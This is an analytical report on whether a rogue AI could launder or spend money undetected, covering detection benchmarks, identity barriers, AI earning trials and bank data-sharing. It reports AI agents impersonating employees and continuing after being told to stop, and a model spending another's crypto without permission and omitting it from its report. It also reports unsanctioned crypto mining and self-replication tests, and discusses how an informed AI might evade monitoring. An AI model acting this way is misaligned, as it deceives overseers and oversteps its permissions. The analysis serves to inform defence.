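A detector can also use information from outside the payment record. The new dataset by Chen and colleagues includes a profile of every account holder, with details such as their economic circumstances or type of business. It covers about three million payments over a year, and roughly one in 653 is illicit. The researchers trained detectors with and without the profiles. Multi-GIN, Multi-PNA and Multi-GAT are graph networks, "EU" marks a variant of Multi-GIN, and LightGBM is another tree-based program.

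| Detector | Average precision, payments only | Average precision, with profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-GIN | 0.288 | 0.317 |
| Multi-GIN+EU | 0.269 | 0.318 |
| Multi-PNA | 0.351 | 0.375 |
| Multi-GAT | 0.278 | 0.292 |
| XGBoost | 0.172 | About 0.206 |
| LightGBM | 0.031 | About 0.155 |

All six detectors improved, though the graph networks improved only modestly. LightGBM improved most, partly because it started so low. Without profiles, it ranked illicit payments below lawful ones more often than above them.

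These gains may be smaller at a real bank. The simulation generated lawful payments from the profiles, so honest customers behaved much as their profiles predicted. Real customers change jobs or start businesses without telling their bank. The simulated profiles were also true, whereas an informed adversary could give the bank a false profile that fitted its planned payments.

Chen and colleagues made detection harder by placing illicit payments in accounts where they fit the usual activity. The profiles still helped detect these payments, which suggests that a launderer needs a closer match to remove the signal completely. Maintaining that match would limit how the launderer could use the account, and none of these experiments measures this limitation.

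### From artificial data to a real bank

An AI could try to practise on a simulated bank before approaching a real one. Östman and colleagues judged this risk minimal when they released their simulator. Outsiders cannot see how a bank's detection system works, so they cannot reproduce it or test themselves against it. Simulated payments are also much simpler than real ones. Results at a real bank depend on its thresholds, its customers and how its staff label past cases, which outsiders mostly cannot observe.

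The researchers had an interest in reaching this conclusion because they wanted to publish their tool, but their reasons are sound within limits. They apply best to practice that depends on the details of one bank. Results from practising with substitute models suggest that some lessons carry over to a different detector, so the risk may be small but not negligible. Östman and colleagues themselves say that public release may need to be restricted as artificial data becomes more realistic.

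The same differences make it hard to draw conclusions about real banks. Östman and colleagues note that their simulated institutions do not differ in customers, identity checks or products. The simulated launderers also cannot adapt their behaviour after being detected, which is the ability that matters most here.

The two main experiments had similar results, but they support each other less than they appear to because both used artificial data from IBM, and a peculiarity of that data could have affected both results. In *TransXion*, edits with feedback lowered the graph network's score by about 20%, and the restricted attack by Heijmans and colleagues lowered it by up to 20%.

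Detectors also tend to do much better on artificial data than monitoring systems do in practice. Most alerts from rule-based systems are false, but *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 84% of the payments its detector flagged in the team's own artificial data were illicit, and that the detector found 97% of the illicit payments. Some of this difference must come from better methods, but some probably comes from artificial laundering being easier to recognise than real laundering. An attack that lowers an excellent detector's score by a fifth might affect a poor detector quite differently.

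No published experiment appears to have tested an adaptive launderer against a bank's working monitoring system, or even against a laundering detector trained on real bank records. The closest tests on real records are those on client predictions and card fraud. A bank that had run such an experiment would have good reasons not to publish it, so the lack of published results does not show that nobody has tried.

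There also seems to be no published test of an AI agent that plans and carries out laundering from start to finish, even in a simulation. *AMLNet* describes its simulated launderers as "agents", but they follow fixed rules that human experts adjust between runs. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on 24 real cases from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, but those agents trace illicit funds rather than move them. The language model in *TransXion* comes closest to an AI launderer, but it edited payments between existing accounts and could add another account without persuading a bank to open one.

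## What knowledge of red flags does not supply: identities, accounts and a source of funds

A simulation can add an account by adding an entry to a dataset, but a real account requires a bank to accept the customer, who then needs money to deposit and someone to pay. The table lists these needs, the controls on each, and how much knowing the published red flags would help.

| What a rogue AI needs | Main controls | What knowing the red flags adds |
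|---|---|---|
| A legal or borrowed identity | Identity checks during customer due diligence | Some idea of which applicants look odd, but no documents or personal history |
| An account | The bank's decision to open it and keep it open | Some idea of what leads banks to close accounts |
| A plausible source of income | Comparison of payments with the customer's stated work or business | Some idea of which explanations sound weak, but no income |
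| Counterparties (people or firms to trade with) | The counterparties' own checks, sanctions lists and monitoring at their banks | Some idea of which partners attract attention, but no reason for anyone to deal with the AI |
| A way to spend | The seller's checks on its customers | Probably little, since the lists describe the spending of criminals and terrorists |

### An identity and an account

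To get an account, an AI would have to act through a person or a company. A willing person with real documents would be more useful for this than any knowledge of red flags. But that person could keep the money, lose interest or go to the police, and might have to answer the bank's questions about a business they do not understand. Typologies may give an AI some idea of which questions to expect, but the bank can still check the answers against company records and later account activity.

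A criminal can create a false identity without a willing helper. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 survey of current and possible risks, describes criminals in one country who used AI-generated images to help open bank accounts under partly invented identities. So lacking a passport may hinder a rogue AI less than it seems to. But FATF does not say how many such attempts banks rejected, and authorities could report only the cases they had discovered. Banks are also adding stronger tests of whether a live person is in front of the camera, and officials in another country describe the situation as an arms race. Knowing the red flags for payments is of little use in passing these tests.

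A company can hold an account too, but somebody has to register it. AUSTRAC is Australia's financial intelligence unit and anti-money-laundering regulator. Its *Money laundering update 2026* (2026) notes that lawyers, accountants and firms that set up companies and trusts have their own anti-money-laundering duties from 1 July 2026. An AI that used one of them to form a company would face a check before it reached a bank.

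The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes letting AI agents openly run companies, called "A-corps", so that the law could tell one agent from another. A bank could then ask which A-corp it was dealing with and get a truthful answer. This would help banks identify agents that register, but a rogue AI would still have reasons to hide.

In October 2026, AI agents were getting into American banks through existing customers. Many customers had given agents their login details without the bank's approval, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which drew on Axios reporting. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that banks cannot reliably tell an agent that a customer has authorised from a malicious program. Several banks are now blocking outside agents or limiting them to reading account information. The head of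 the brokerage Charles Schwab said it was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

An agent in this position acts under an identity the bank has already checked, so it does not have to pass due diligence itself. But it depends on a customer who can read the statements, change the password or complain.

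### Whether an AI could earn its keep

The RepliBench tests of self-replication include simplified versions of passing a financial firm's identity checks and buying computing power. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power but were worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

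The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where an AI would have to complete several steps in a row while remaining undetected. Suppose there are five steps, and each succeeds with probability s regardless of the others. The chance of completing all five is:

P(all five succeed) = s^5

This is about 8% when s is 60%, and 59% when s is 90%. I invented these steps rather than taking them from RepliBench, but they show how moderate progress on single tasks can greatly improve the chance of completing a sequence. The models in those results are more than a year old, so the institute's judgement may be out of date. An AI that could try again after each failure would also do better than the formula suggests, unless a failure alerted somebody.

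More recent tests measure how well models earn money. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), models run a simulated coffee-roasting business in an economy of AI agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,900 in simulated money and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,400. The next best, Claude Opus 5.5, earned about a third as much. It sold about as much as Sonnet, but its gross margin was 24% against Sonnet's 52%. Three models earned less than a simple program included for comparison, and even Sonnet earned only about half of an optimistic estimate of what was achievable.

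*CoffeeBench* gives the model a business to run, so it does not test whether the model could have set one up. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a model $5,000, a computer with internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. The model made nothing in any of four runs, according to Akerman, a law firm. Four days is a short time to start a business, and a longer trial might have gone better. At the $75 a day that Bollinger and colleagues estimated for a highly active agent, $5,000 would buy about 67 days of computing. An agent that kept earning nothing would then have to stop or find computing power some other way.

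An agent that pays for its own computing also has to decide how much of it to spend on looking for work. Sonnet earned far less in *CoffeeBench* when the researchers set it to reason less. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, a blog post about an informal trial, describes an agent with a small computing budget that kept reasoning about what remained and ruled out options it thought it could not afford. Another agent, with a hundred times the budget, explored more widely, opened an account on a website that pays tips for small jobs, and submitted five answers for a possible $10. None was approved, so neither agent earned anything.

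Agents have done better in real businesses when people supplied what they lacked. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in such settings, has agents running shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) reports that one advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made job offers. People still do the physical work. Andon Labs formally employed every worker at its Stockholm café, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona, the agent running the café, emailed alcohol-licensing officials under an employee's name because it reasoned that the officials would answer a person faster. After staff told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

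Mona could deal with counterparties, but it relied on an existing company to employ people and on human names to deal with officials. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that systems able to acquire, manage and spend resources are a qualitatively new class of AI. The tests so far suggest that current models can manage a business more easily than they can acquire one.

An AI might also take computing power without paying, in which case a bank would have no payment to examine, as with the Hugging Face intrusion. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, agents' success rate at copying themselves by breaking into other computers rose from 6% to 81% in a year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability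 to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which might run at the company's expense.

### AI agents that have moved money

The closest documented case to a rogue AI spending money involved tokens with no monetary value. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was working on a programming task that required cryptocurrency on a test network. It found someone else's account, spent some of the balance without permission and did not mention this in its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. The company concluded that a model can rely on its own judgement about likely harm instead of getting the account holder's permission.

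This case is evidence that a model can spend someone else's funds without being told to. It is weak evidence about laundering, because the model was trying to finish a task and did not have to deal with a bank.

Other incidents that sound similar had different causes. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent away its entire cryptocurrency holdings, nominally worth about €200,000, after a user asked for a small sum as a joke. Infobae's *Intentó hacer una broma a un agente IA* (2026) reports that the recipient converted part of them into tens of thousands of euros. The agent's developers had given it direct control of the wallet, so it had the authority to make payments, and the loss came from its very poor judgment.

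In March 2025, about $100,000 left a wallet linked to aixbt, an AI trading agent. Posts from the agent's account said that somebody had tricked it, but Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that a person connected with the project said an intruder had got into the system that controlled it. If that is right, a human thief used the agent. The conflicting explanations also suggest that an agent's own explanation is not a reliable guide to who made a payment.

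The agents in American bank accounts were mostly following their customers' instructions. Axios also found signs that agents had taken actions their customers had not approved. But the example CBS News gives is a complaint call to a bank, and the Axios reporter said the agents were not draining accounts.

Two further cases involve obtaining resources rather than moving money. *Rogue AI agent went off script to secretly mine cryptocurrency* (Edwards, 2026) describes a model that began mining cryptocurrency without permission during training. The article is second-hand, so it deserves some caution. In cyber tests described by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside technical services, and the UK AI Security Institute considered these registrations unsanctioned. Such services presumably require much less from a new customer than a bank does.

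No public case appears to show an AI opening a bank account on its own initiative and moving real money through it. A successful case might never become public, but nothing in the known cases suggests that the identity problem has been easy to solve.

### How criminals use AI, according to FATF and AUSTRAC

Statements by authorities about AI and money laundering are mainly about human criminals, and they mix reports of what has happened with forecasts.

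Most of the cases FATF observed are frauds. In one, criminals used AI-generated video to impersonate senior executives in a meeting and persuaded a finance chief to transfer $25 million. The authorities froze part of the money. In another, criminals made a false news broadcast to promote shares in a fraudulent company. A national financial intelligence unit uncovered the scheme through reports from banks, cryptocurrency firms and the public.

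FATF's forecasts go much further, and include AI agents that run entire laundering operations with little human oversight and models that imitate ordinary customers' payments. FATF also warns that somebody could train an AI on typology reports and guidance to recognise and avoid red flags. This is the main concern about an informed adversary, but FATF gives no example of anyone doing it. It says that several of its scenarios come from real cases but does not identify them, so they are hard to use as evidence.

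AUSTRAC separates the two somewhat more clearly. It says criminals increasingly use AI to fabricate identities, impersonate people, forge documents and launder the proceeds of scams. It *expects* AI to make laundering that imitates legitimate customers more efficient and sophisticated. Several contributors to its assessment thought AI might reduce the need for professional helpers in some cases. AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, went slightly further in an agency statement, saying technology was already automating some manual laundering techniques. Neither document gives figures for how often this happens.

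Most of the specific criminal uses of AI that FATF and AUSTRAC have observed involve identities and documents. Criminals therefore seem to get more help from AI with these, which knowledge of red flags does not supply, than with the red flags themselves. This is a problem for anyone who relies on due diligence to keep a rogue AI out.

But forged documents can be detected. FATF describes a bank that noticed suspicious payments by a company and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer, and the bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious. Similar repetition could expose an AI that produced many false documents, and copies of the same model might repeat one another without detecting it.

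### When the money is honestly earned

In the scenario by Bollinger and colleagues, the rewards for finding software flaws may not be criminal proceeds, and paying for computing is not terrorist financing. Red flags for money laundering and terrorist financing could then miss the AI because it is committing neither offence.

Earnings that look lawful may not be. An AI that lied about its identity to get a contract might have committed fraud, or made its human helper a party to fraud, and the payment could then count as criminal proceeds. Whether it did would depend on the country's law and on what the client cared about. A company that wants its software fixed may not mind who found the flaw, but one that hired a named engineer probably would mind who did the work. A bank would rarely have enough information to tell whether the payment was lawful.

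The bank could still find the account odd. The person named on it might not control it, which is a concern in ordinary laundering too, and the income might not fit the customer's profile. If a retired teacher's account starts receiving rewards from foreign software companies and almost all the money goes to computing, the bank has good reason to ask questions. An American bank that got no reasonable answer would have to file a report.

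The trouble is that unusual but honest customers are far more common than rogue AIs. Let π be the share of accounts that a rogue AI controls, a the chance that such an account shows a particular sign, and b the chance that an ordinary account shows it. Then:

P(rogue AI | sign) = πa / [πa + (1 − π)b]

Suppose rogue AIs control one account in a million, and the sign appears in 80% of those accounts and 1% of ordinary ones. An account with the sign then has about a one in 12,500 chance of belonging to a rogue AI. With two such independent signs, the chance is about one in 157. With three, it is about one in three.

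These numbers are invented, and real signs would not be independent. A self-employed programmer may have foreign clients, irregular income and large computing bills, so seeing all three would add much less evidence than calculated. A different kind of evidence, such as a customer's inability to explain their own business, would probably help more.

Automated payments are also becoming a less distinctive sign. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connections between AI systems and financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let the AI take actions such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. As more people use agents like these, b rises for any sign based on automation.

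An AI that earned its money legally would therefore gain little from studying how launderers disguise criminal money, because its main difficulty would be hiding who controls the account.

### Traces that survive the payment

A payment that raises no alert still leaves records at both banks and with the seller. Investigators can return to those records when they learn something new, so an adversary who triggers no alert today cannot know which details will matter later. The FBI returned to such records when it identified the man who had sent the 9/11 hijackers money under false names.

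Public blockchain records are even more accessible, because anyone can read past transfers between addresses. The records do not include names, so investigators usually need to link an address to an identified customer. In the fraudulent share offering, the authorities traced the money from a central account into cryptocurrency, but false identities made it hard to establish who owned the wallets.

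AUSTRAC thinks tracing funds is getting harder. Funds move quickly across borders and through decentralised services, while the legal duties on cryptocurrency firms apply mainly where customers exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An AI that earned and spent cryptocurrency might rarely need to make such exchanges, although it would still have to deal with whoever sold it computing power.

The firm that sells the agent computing power may be more important than the owner of the wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, notes that a wallet lets an agent make payments without human approval but does not make it independent, because an administrator can still shut down the servers it runs on. *How to Count AIs* also treats computing power as essential to an agent. Police generally have to find and arrest a person to stop a human launderer, but finding the machine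 may be enough to stop an AI, and a payment for computing leads towards the firm that can switch that machine off.

This works only if investigators act before the AI moves or copies itself elsewhere, and an ordinary-looking payment gives them little reason to hurry. OpenAI took three months to discover that one of its models had spent someone else's tokens.

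## Machine-learning detection and data shared between banks

Machine learning might reduce the number of false alerts, and shared data might let monitoring systems connect an ordinary-looking payment with activity at other banks. Investigators would then have more reason to act quickly on such a payment. How much either would add depends on how well monitoring works now, which is hard to find out.

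### What monitoring yields now

Many writers claim that at least 95% of alerts are false, often without giving a source. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has an Innovation Hub that tests technology for them. The Hub's *Project Hertha* says more cautiously that reports have suggested rates "as high as 95%" at many banks, and cites a 2024 journal article by Oztas and colleagues. That article is a qualitative analysis of views from the industry, so the figure is closer to an informed impression than a count.

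A false-positive rate of up to 95% means that up to 95% of *alerts* concern lawful activity, not that banks flag 95% of lawful customers. An alert usually counts as false because an analyst closed it, and the analyst may have been wrong.

American financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). The total for 2025 was 4.8 million, according to OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a law firm's summary of FinCEN's annual report.

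Nobody knows how many of these reports were useful. According to MeriTalk, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped. GAO (2024) adds that the government does not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across agencies, so it is hard to know whether its efforts work.

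The criminal investigation division of the IRS, the US tax authority, reports in *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* that 11.7% of its investigations in fiscal year 2025 originated from a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and most of the rest with a report of a large cash transaction. Suspicious activity reports therefore started roughly one in ten of all the division's investigations. Nearly 80% of investigations had at least one such report associated with the main subject.

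These are percentages of investigations, and the percentage of *reports* that help an investigation could be tiny. Even if the division had opened 10,000 investigations that year, only about 1,000 would have started with a suspicious activity report, out of 4.8 million filed. But other agencies use the reports too, several reports can concern the same person, and a report that starts nothing may help an investigator years later. According to GAO, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the cash transaction reports filed from 2014 through 2023. Banks must file those reports for large cash transactions whether or not they are suspicious, so the percentage probably does not apply to suspicious activity reports.

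### What models can detect that rules cannot

A *supervised* model learns to score accounts from past cases that people have labelled as illicit or lawful. Unlike a rule, it can flag an account that stays within every limit if its combination of features resembles past illicit cases.

*Anomaly detection* looks for accounts that differ from the rest, and it needs no labels. One common method, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to accounts that take only a few splits to separate from the others.

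*Network analysis* uses the links between accounts, with or without labels. Zheng and colleagues adapt PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. An account scores higher the more often a random walk would visit it. The walk starts at an account already under suspicion, follows payments at random from one account to the next, and occasionally jumps back to the start. Zheng and colleagues prove that the method can pick out a laundering group if its members are closely connected to one another and well separated from everybody else.

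Each method could flag behaviour that matches no published typology, but under different conditions.

| Method | When it could flag such behaviour | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The behaviour happens to pass a limit | Anything below the limits |
| Supervised model | The behaviour shares features with past cases | Illicit activity that resembles the lawful cases |
| Anomaly detection | The behaviour is rare among customers | Illicit activity that looks common |
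| Network analysis | The account has links to suspicious accounts, or belongs to an unusual group | A single account that deals only with ordinary firms |

In Project Hertha, researchers found that anomaly detection did much worse than a supervised model on artificial payments. Anomaly detection may seem suited to catching an informed adversary because it does not depend on anything officials have published. Each method flagged 1% of accounts, so flagging at random would have found about 1% of the illicit ones. Anomaly detection found 6% and the supervised model found 39%. For laundering schemes absent from its training data, the supervised model still found 31% of the accounts involved, while anomaly detection found 5%.

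Most unusual customers are honest, which is why 92% to 95% of the accounts that anomaly detection flagged were lawful. An adversary that knew the red flags would also try to look like an ordinary customer. Network analysis would do little to catch a rogue AI that uses one account to buy computing power from a large provider, because thousands of lawful customers also pay that provider.

### Scarce and doubtful labels

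The quality of its labels limits how well a supervised model can detect laundering. Illicit payments are rare, and Zheng and colleagues point out that confirming one takes expert investigators and often several institutions. Laundering methods also vary and change over time, so the few confirmed cases cover only part of them.

One partial remedy is *focal loss*, which Zheng and colleagues use to make a model concentrate on examples it gets wrong. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. During training, the method multiplies the usual penalty for that example by:

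(1 − p)^k

With k = 2, an easy example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its penalty, and a hard one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. This stops millions of easy lawful payments from outweighing the few illicit ones. In their tests, the model missed far fewer illicit payments but raised slightly more false alarms.

Focal loss does not help with wrong labels and could make them more harmful. Suppose a bank has 100 illicit accounts, has found ten, and has labelled the other 90 lawful. If the model correctly gives one of the 90 a high risk score, training counts this as a large error and adjusts the model strongly to lower the score. The ten known accounts are also likely to belong to careless launderers, so the model learns mostly to detect carelessness, while an informed adversary would more often be among the 90.

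A bank's existing rules affect the labels too. Analysts mostly investigate accounts that triggered an alert, so a model trained on their decisions may largely reproduce what the rules already detect. TD Bank left most of its payment volume unmonitored for years, so a model trained on its records would have had very few confirmed cases from those payments.

Anomaly detection avoids these problems during training, but a bank still needs labels to set the cut-off and to check whether the method works. The PageRank method needs at least one suspicious account to start from. If that account's holder is innocent, the method spreads suspicion to their employer, relatives and landlord.

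Feedback from banks would improve the labels. The BIS Innovation Hub recommends that banks report back on every flagged account, including what the investigation concluded and whether the bank closed the account. It cites earlier research in which distinguishing between such outcomes improved detection. For a new system with no history, it suggests using past suspicious activity reports, police intelligence or artificial examples. The artificial examples would depend on experts and on public evidence, which an informed adversary could also read.

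### Why one bank sees only part of a network

Suppose a laundering group spreads its accounts at random over B banks of equal size and moves money among them. For any one bank:

share of the group's transfers it sees = 1 − (1 − 1/B)²

share for which it holds both accounts = 1/B²

With eight banks, each sees about 23% of the transfers and holds both accounts for fewer than 2%. For nearly all the transfers it sees, a bank knows its own customer well but has almost no information about the other party. Twenty connected accounts might look to each bank like two or three unconnected customers.

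The operator of a payment system, which passes payments between banks, sees every transfer sent through it. But it has no record of cash and usually knows much less about customers than their banks do. Project Hertha tested how much the operator's view could add to the banks' own.

### Project Hertha

The BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England created a year of artificial payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. They trained AI models on anonymised bank data to generate realistic customers. They then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports, academic work and expert advice. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit.

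In the main comparison, the simulated banks and the payment system used the same supervised method, XGBoost. Each bank had all the data on its own customers across every payment method, while the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, with codes in place of customers' names. In the shared arrangement, the payment system sent risk scores to the banks, whose models learned when to rely on those scores.

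The researchers trained the models on seven types of scheme over the first nine months and tested them on the last three. They left the other three types out of the training labels to see how the models handled unfamiliar schemes. Every arrangement flagged 1% of accounts.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with payment-system scores | Relative gain for banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
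| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% | 9% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The gains of 12% and 26% are relative. Out of 1,000 illicit accounts, banks working alone would find about 440 and the shared arrangement about 490, so more than half would still go undetected. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall improvement "material, but small". It also gives two average precision scores for banks working alone, 0.44 in the headline results and 0.48 in a later comparison, so the gain on that measure is uncertain.

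Sharing helped most with schemes that involved many accounts at several banks, and it doubled detection accuracy for some of these. The payment system was much less effective at detecting schemes that used few accounts or mixed payment methods. This fits the earlier calculations, in which an adversary that needed many accounts was far more exposed than one that needed a single account. None of the ten types of scheme resembled the activity of an AI agent that earns money lawfully and pays its computing bills, and the data contained no business accounts.

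The baseline was strong because the simulated banks already used machine learning and had correct training labels for the known schemes. A real bank that still relies on rules might gain more from adopting such a system, although most of that gain could come from the better model. A bank with poor labels might gain less.

#### New schemes with familiar signs

The launderers in Hertha could not adapt to the detectors, because the researchers fixed the laundering schemes in advance, as Östman and colleagues did in their tests.

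The new schemes also shared signs with the old ones. One new scheme and one in the training data both combined new accounts, abrupt changes in behaviour and dealings with high-risk countries. These are all common red flags, so the 41% is probably too optimistic if the adversary knows to avoid them.

Using a more advanced model improved detection of new schemes more than sharing data did. With XGBoost, the banks' average precision on new schemes was 0.13 alone and 0.15 with the payment system's scores. With UniTTab, a deep-learning model with the same kind of architecture as language models, it was 0.19 alone and 0.24 with the scores. On known schemes, banks alone did slightly worse with UniTTab (0.49) than with XGBoost (0.52), so results on known schemes would again be a poor guide to choosing a model for detecting new ones.

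#### Why real false-alert rates could be worse

Hertha flagged roughly as many accounts as were illicit, so when banks alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, about 56% of their flags were false. That looks much better than 95%, but part of the difference could come from how common crime was in the data. As with the signs of a rogue AI, the rarer illicit accounts are, the larger the share of flags that fall on lawful customers.

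In Hertha, 1% of accounts were illicit, and the banks flagged 44% of the illicit accounts and about 0.57% of the lawful ones. If only one account in 1,000 were illicit and the detector flagged the same share of each group, 93% of its flags would be false. A bank whose alerts are nearly all false may therefore have a reasonable detector and few criminal customers.

Banks can reduce false alerts by flagging fewer accounts. When the payment system flagged only the riskiest 0.2%, just 5% of its flags were false, but it would have found only about a fifth of the illicit accounts. An evader would only need to look less suspicious than the flagged accounts to escape such a system.

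### Project Aurora and the lack of results from real banks

An earlier BIS project, Aurora, reported much larger gains. Its artificial data covered 29 financial institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts, according to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. Joint analysis detected three times as much laundering and reduced false positives by up to 80%.

Aurora compared joint analysis with rules applied by each bank separately, so it changed both the detection method and the data. Hertha changed only the data, which is probably one reason its gain was 12% instead of threefold. The countries, data and laundering schemes also differed, so the gap between the two results does not measure the effect of machine learning alone.

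The BIS Innovation Hub concluded from Aurora that real-world trials were essential. There seem to be no independently reported results from a working system showing whether either project's gains persist with real customers, poorly labelled data and launderers who adapt. Banks and software companies publish success stories, but they choose which results to release and rarely give outsiders enough data to check them.

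### Whether banks would share honestly

Hertha assumes that everybody cooperates, but a bank may have good reasons not to. A bank that warns others about a customer may have to pay for an investigation, annoy a profitable client and reveal information to its competitors, while much of the benefit goes to other banks.

Ni and colleagues study these incentives for *federated learning*, which lets banks build a joint model without exchanging customers' records. Each bank trains the model on its own data and sends only the model's numerical settings to a coordinator, who averages them and sends the result back. The settings can still reveal some information about a bank's data. A bank can also distort the settings it sends to make its customers look less risky.

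Even without dishonesty, federated learning had mixed results in the simulation. Compared with separate models, it cut the share of missed illicit payments by 9.8 percentage points but raised the false-alarm rate by 1.5 points. Because only 0.42% of the payments were illicit, this meant roughly 37 extra false alarms for each extra illicit payment found. Average precision rose by 7.7 points in the Spanish market and fell by 6.1 points in the Chinese one.

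To encourage honesty, their incentive scheme uses a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which gives a bank its highest expected credit when it reports what it actually believes. A standard example works like this. A bank reports a probability p that a payment is illicit and later receives a credit of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the payment was illicit and 0 if not. If the bank really believes the probability is q, its expected credit is:

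1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The bank can change only the last term, which is smallest when the bank reports the probability it believes (p = q). A bank that believes the chance is 30% but reports 10% loses 0.04 in expected credit. The bank therefore does better by reporting honestly if that credit is worth more to it than the trouble it would avoid by playing down the risk.

Ni and colleagues simulated several arrangements and compared the welfare from each with that of an ideal arrangement in which all participants share data honestly. Welfare here means the value of detection minus the costs of compliance, leaked information and lost business.

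| Arrangement | Average precision | Illicit payments missed | Welfare as a share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.432 | 21.9% | 54% |
| Mandatory sharing without incentives | 0.438 | 21.4% | 56% |
| Voluntary sharing without incentives | 0.446 | 20.7% | 62% |
| Sharing with the incentive scheme | 0.471 | 10.4% | 87% |
| Ideal | 0.496 | 6.8% | 100% |

In the simulation, requiring every bank to share data worked only slightly better than no sharing, because banks complied formally but understated the risks. The mandate therefore did not backfire, contrary to the paper's title. The incentive scheme roughly halved the proportion of illicit payments missed. Ni and colleagues prove that sharing can be worse than no sharing when competition is intense, but their proof assumes that a joint model built on distorted reports detects less than the banks' separate models would.

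The 87% is best read as an illustration, because the seven participants were whole national markets, not individual banks. Ni and colleagues fitted the costs and the strength of competition to IBM's artificial payment data, which is a poor guide to how real banks compete. They apply their warning about mandates to section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets American financial institutions share information about suspected laundering. But participation in that programme is voluntary, so it is closer to the arrangement that reached 62%.

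The scheme would also be hard to run because it can credit a bank only after somebody confirms whether a payment was illicit. GAO found that American agencies rarely track even whether a report was useful.

An adversary can respond to sharing by using banks that do not take part. In the model, let d be the difference in the chance of detection between payments inside and outside the arrangement, and c the extra cost of going outside. The adversary then moves this share of its illicit payments outside:

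d / (d + c)

If d is 0.3, three-quarters of the money moves outside the group when c is 0.1 in the same units, and a quarter does when c is 0.9. Sharing among a few banks may therefore displace much of the laundering, and better detection within the group makes moving more attractive. Ni and colleagues prove that, in their model, a bank's contribution depends on the volume and riskiness of its payments with other banks, not on its total size, so the biggest banks are not necessarily the best ones to add.

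### What slows defenders down

An adversary can change its behaviour at any time, but before changing its model a bank has to wait for labels, test the new version and be ready to justify it to examiners. Suppose investigators need six months to confirm enough cases and the bank needs another three to validate the retrained model. If the adversary changes its behaviour every three months, the model will be about three changes out of date when the bank deploys it. Adversarial training could shorten the wait for labels, since a bank can produce its own altered examples, but the bank would still have to validate the result.

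Privacy law limits the data available for this work. Hertha used codes instead of names, and the BIS Innovation Hub says a real system would need consent from the institutions and ultimately from their customers. The project did not cover the legal questions. Designers would also have to avoid tipping off suspects, which becomes harder as more institutions receive each warning.

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, adopted in 2024, applies from July 2027. It allows banks to form partnerships to share information after supervisors have checked the arrangements, but limits the sharing mainly to higher-risk customers. That is much narrower than Hertha's analysis of everybody's payments. An informed adversary would want an account that no bank considers risky, and such an account might never come within a partnership's scope.

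The regulation also allows AI systems to make decisions, but a person must be meaningfully involved in any decision to refuse or drop a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation, except about a suspicious transaction report. Banks already have to explain alerts to their own analysts and examiners. The BIS Innovation Hub notes that alerts are easier to explain with decision trees than with deep learning, although deep learning was better at detecting new schemes in Hertha. A bank can train another model to estimate which features influenced a score, but the resulting explanation is approximate.

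In the United States, FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to judge banks' programmes on how effective they are against illicit finance, rather than on technical compliance alone. If a bank had set up its programme properly, regulators could take certain supervisory or enforcement actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how it ran the programme. The proposal would also give banks credit for using AI and federated learning effectively, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*.

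FinCEN also tried to address banks' fear that regulators will punish them for trying something new. The law firm Pillsbury quotes FinCEN's assurance that responsible experiments would not create additional risk of significant enforcement action "solely based on the use of innovative technologies". This would help a bank that wanted to test a new detector alongside its rules, but would not protect one whose new detector left a serious gap in its monitoring.

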